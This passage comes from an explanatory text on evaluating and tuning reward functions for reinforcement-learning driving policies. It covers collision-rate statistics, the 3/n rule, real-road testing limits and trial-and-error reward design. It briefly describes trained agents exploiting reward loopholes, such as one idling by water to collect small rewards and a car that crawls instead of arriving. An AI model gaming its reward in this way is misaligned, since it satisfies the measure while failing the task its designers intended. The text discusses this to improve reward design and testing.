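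The same dilution affects which policy gets tested. Xie and Liu saved policies throughout training and kept the one with the highest average return on 500 validation states. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 runs would usually have no collisions in such a set, so safety could hardly affect the selection. A designer could shortlist policies by return and then choose the one with the lowest collision rate on a much larger set.

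RCPI's single collision shows that this specification allows very safe driving, at least by the specification's own definition of a collision. The other three algorithms estimate future returns with a network, and errors in those estimates feed into later training targets. RCPI instead adds up the rewards of complete simulated drives, which it can do because the simulator is deterministic and can be queried without limit. However, it used more than 200 times as many steps as DQN, and it simulated new steps for every update, whereas DQN mostly reused stored ones.

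### How many runs a low crash rate needs

The difference between FVI's 20 collisions and D-DDPG's 26 may be due to chance. If the two had the same true collision rate, a split at least this uneven would occur almost half the time. A designer would need about 200,000 independent runs for each method to reliably tell a rate of 0.10% from one of 0.13%.

Xie and Liu's runs aren't fully independent, because the five policies faced the same 4,000 starts, and a start that is difficult for one policy may be difficult for all five. The gap between 20 and 79 collisions would be too large to attribute to chance if the runs were independent, but one bad training run could have caused many of DQN's collisions. Reporting the count for each trained policy would show whether this happened.

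A test with no crashes also leaves the true crash rate uncertain. If that rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no crash in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so higher rates are unlikely. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this $3/n$ rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

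| Runs without a crash | Upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 1,333 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 |
| 4.8 million | 1 in 1.6 million |

With one crash, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. RCPI's result is compatible with a crash rate as high as about one in 4,200, even if all 20,000 runs were independent.

The last row corresponds to the earlier estimate that human drivers have one junction crash in 1.6 million crossings. At 40 steps per crossing, 4.8 million crossings take 192 million steps. A simulator that handles 50,000 vehicle steps per second, like the one Rowe and colleagues built for camera images, would run them in a little over an hour.

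Such numbers are much harder to reach on real roads. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The same rule gives this figure, since 3 divided by the rate is about 275 million. Kalra and Paddock conclude in the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a vehicle goes on sale.

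Simulation can provide a large enough sample, but it only measures crashes in the simulated world. Millions of collision-free crossings among cars that never change speed are little evidence of how the trained car would handle a driver who brakes unexpectedly. The runs must also cover the mix of situations the designer cares about. In Xie and Liu's easiest layout, none of the four algorithms had a collision, so testing only there would have hidden the differences in safety between them.

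### Tuning rewards by trial and error

If a check fails after training, the obvious response is to change a reward weight and train again. Knox and colleagues selected ten papers and asked the team behind each how it had designed its reward function. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the weights or terms until the trained policy drove satisfactorily.

The designer may overfit the reward weights to the algorithm, training time and scenes used during tuning. A comparison between algorithms then favours the one used for tuning. Designers also tend to train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more opportunity to learn to exploit a loophole that did not appear in the trials.

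In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world where an agent must drink before it can eat. They varied the discount factor, learning rate and algorithm. Some reward functions that worked very well in one setting did badly in another, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated between settings.

They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward function to their algorithm or its settings, and 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy didn't do the intended task. Many had judged how good each situation was on its own, whereas a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over time. With a small reward for having drunk, an agent may collect more in total by staying beside the water than by going to eat. A reward for staying in lane can likewise keep a car from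 reaching its destination if arriving earns no reward.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The designer may tune shaping rewards if they are separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution, not the task. The designer may also correct the true reward when a policy's behaviour shows that the reward measures the task wrongly. For example, if a car trained with Xie and Liu's reward crawled, the designer could add the missing reward for arrival. Slow learning would not justify lowering the collision penalty.

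The agreement score lets designers do some of this work without training an agent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could watch 15 pairs of recorded landings and compare the returns, but only six also received the score. Agents trained with those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The participants with the score also reported about 30% less mental workload. The groups were small and results varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

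Language models can now run the whole loop of writing a reward function, training a policy and revising the reward. Some systems check a new reward function on stored drives before training with it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a system called CARD, which tests whether the function ranks successful attempts above failed ones. This automates the scoring of drives by hand and takes far less computation than training a policy.

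Automation still requires a sound measure of success. The study's best methods scored highest on its robot benchmarks, but none consistently completed the harder tasks in a natural way. In one case, a model judged video clips whose camera angle hid the relevant outcome, and people noticed this only when they looked at the clips. For driving, a designer should keep some scenes and measures out of the tuning loop and use them only for the final test.

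### Reporting more than a single score

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging measures of real task performance separately from the training reward. This makes it possible to see during training, rather than afterwards, that the collision rate is rising along with the return. For a driving policy, the useful measures are the shares of drives that end in arrival, collision, leaving the road or running out of time, along with rule violations and comfort.

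A combined score can hide large differences between networks, even when it isn't the training reward, so choosing between them requires the separate figures. On CARLA's test routes, the two networks trained by Sisask and colleagues had almost the same driving score. Deep Sets completed an average of 56% of each route, while the Transformer completed 84% but lost more points for infractions. The Transformer collided with other vehicles an eighth as often as Deep Sets but ran red lights almost twice as often.

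Xie and Liu report collisions separately from return, which revealed DQN's poor safety. They don't report arrivals, so a run without a collision may have ended at the 80-step limit with the car still waiting. The hand-scored drives show that their reward function can give an unfinished crossing a higher score than a finished one.
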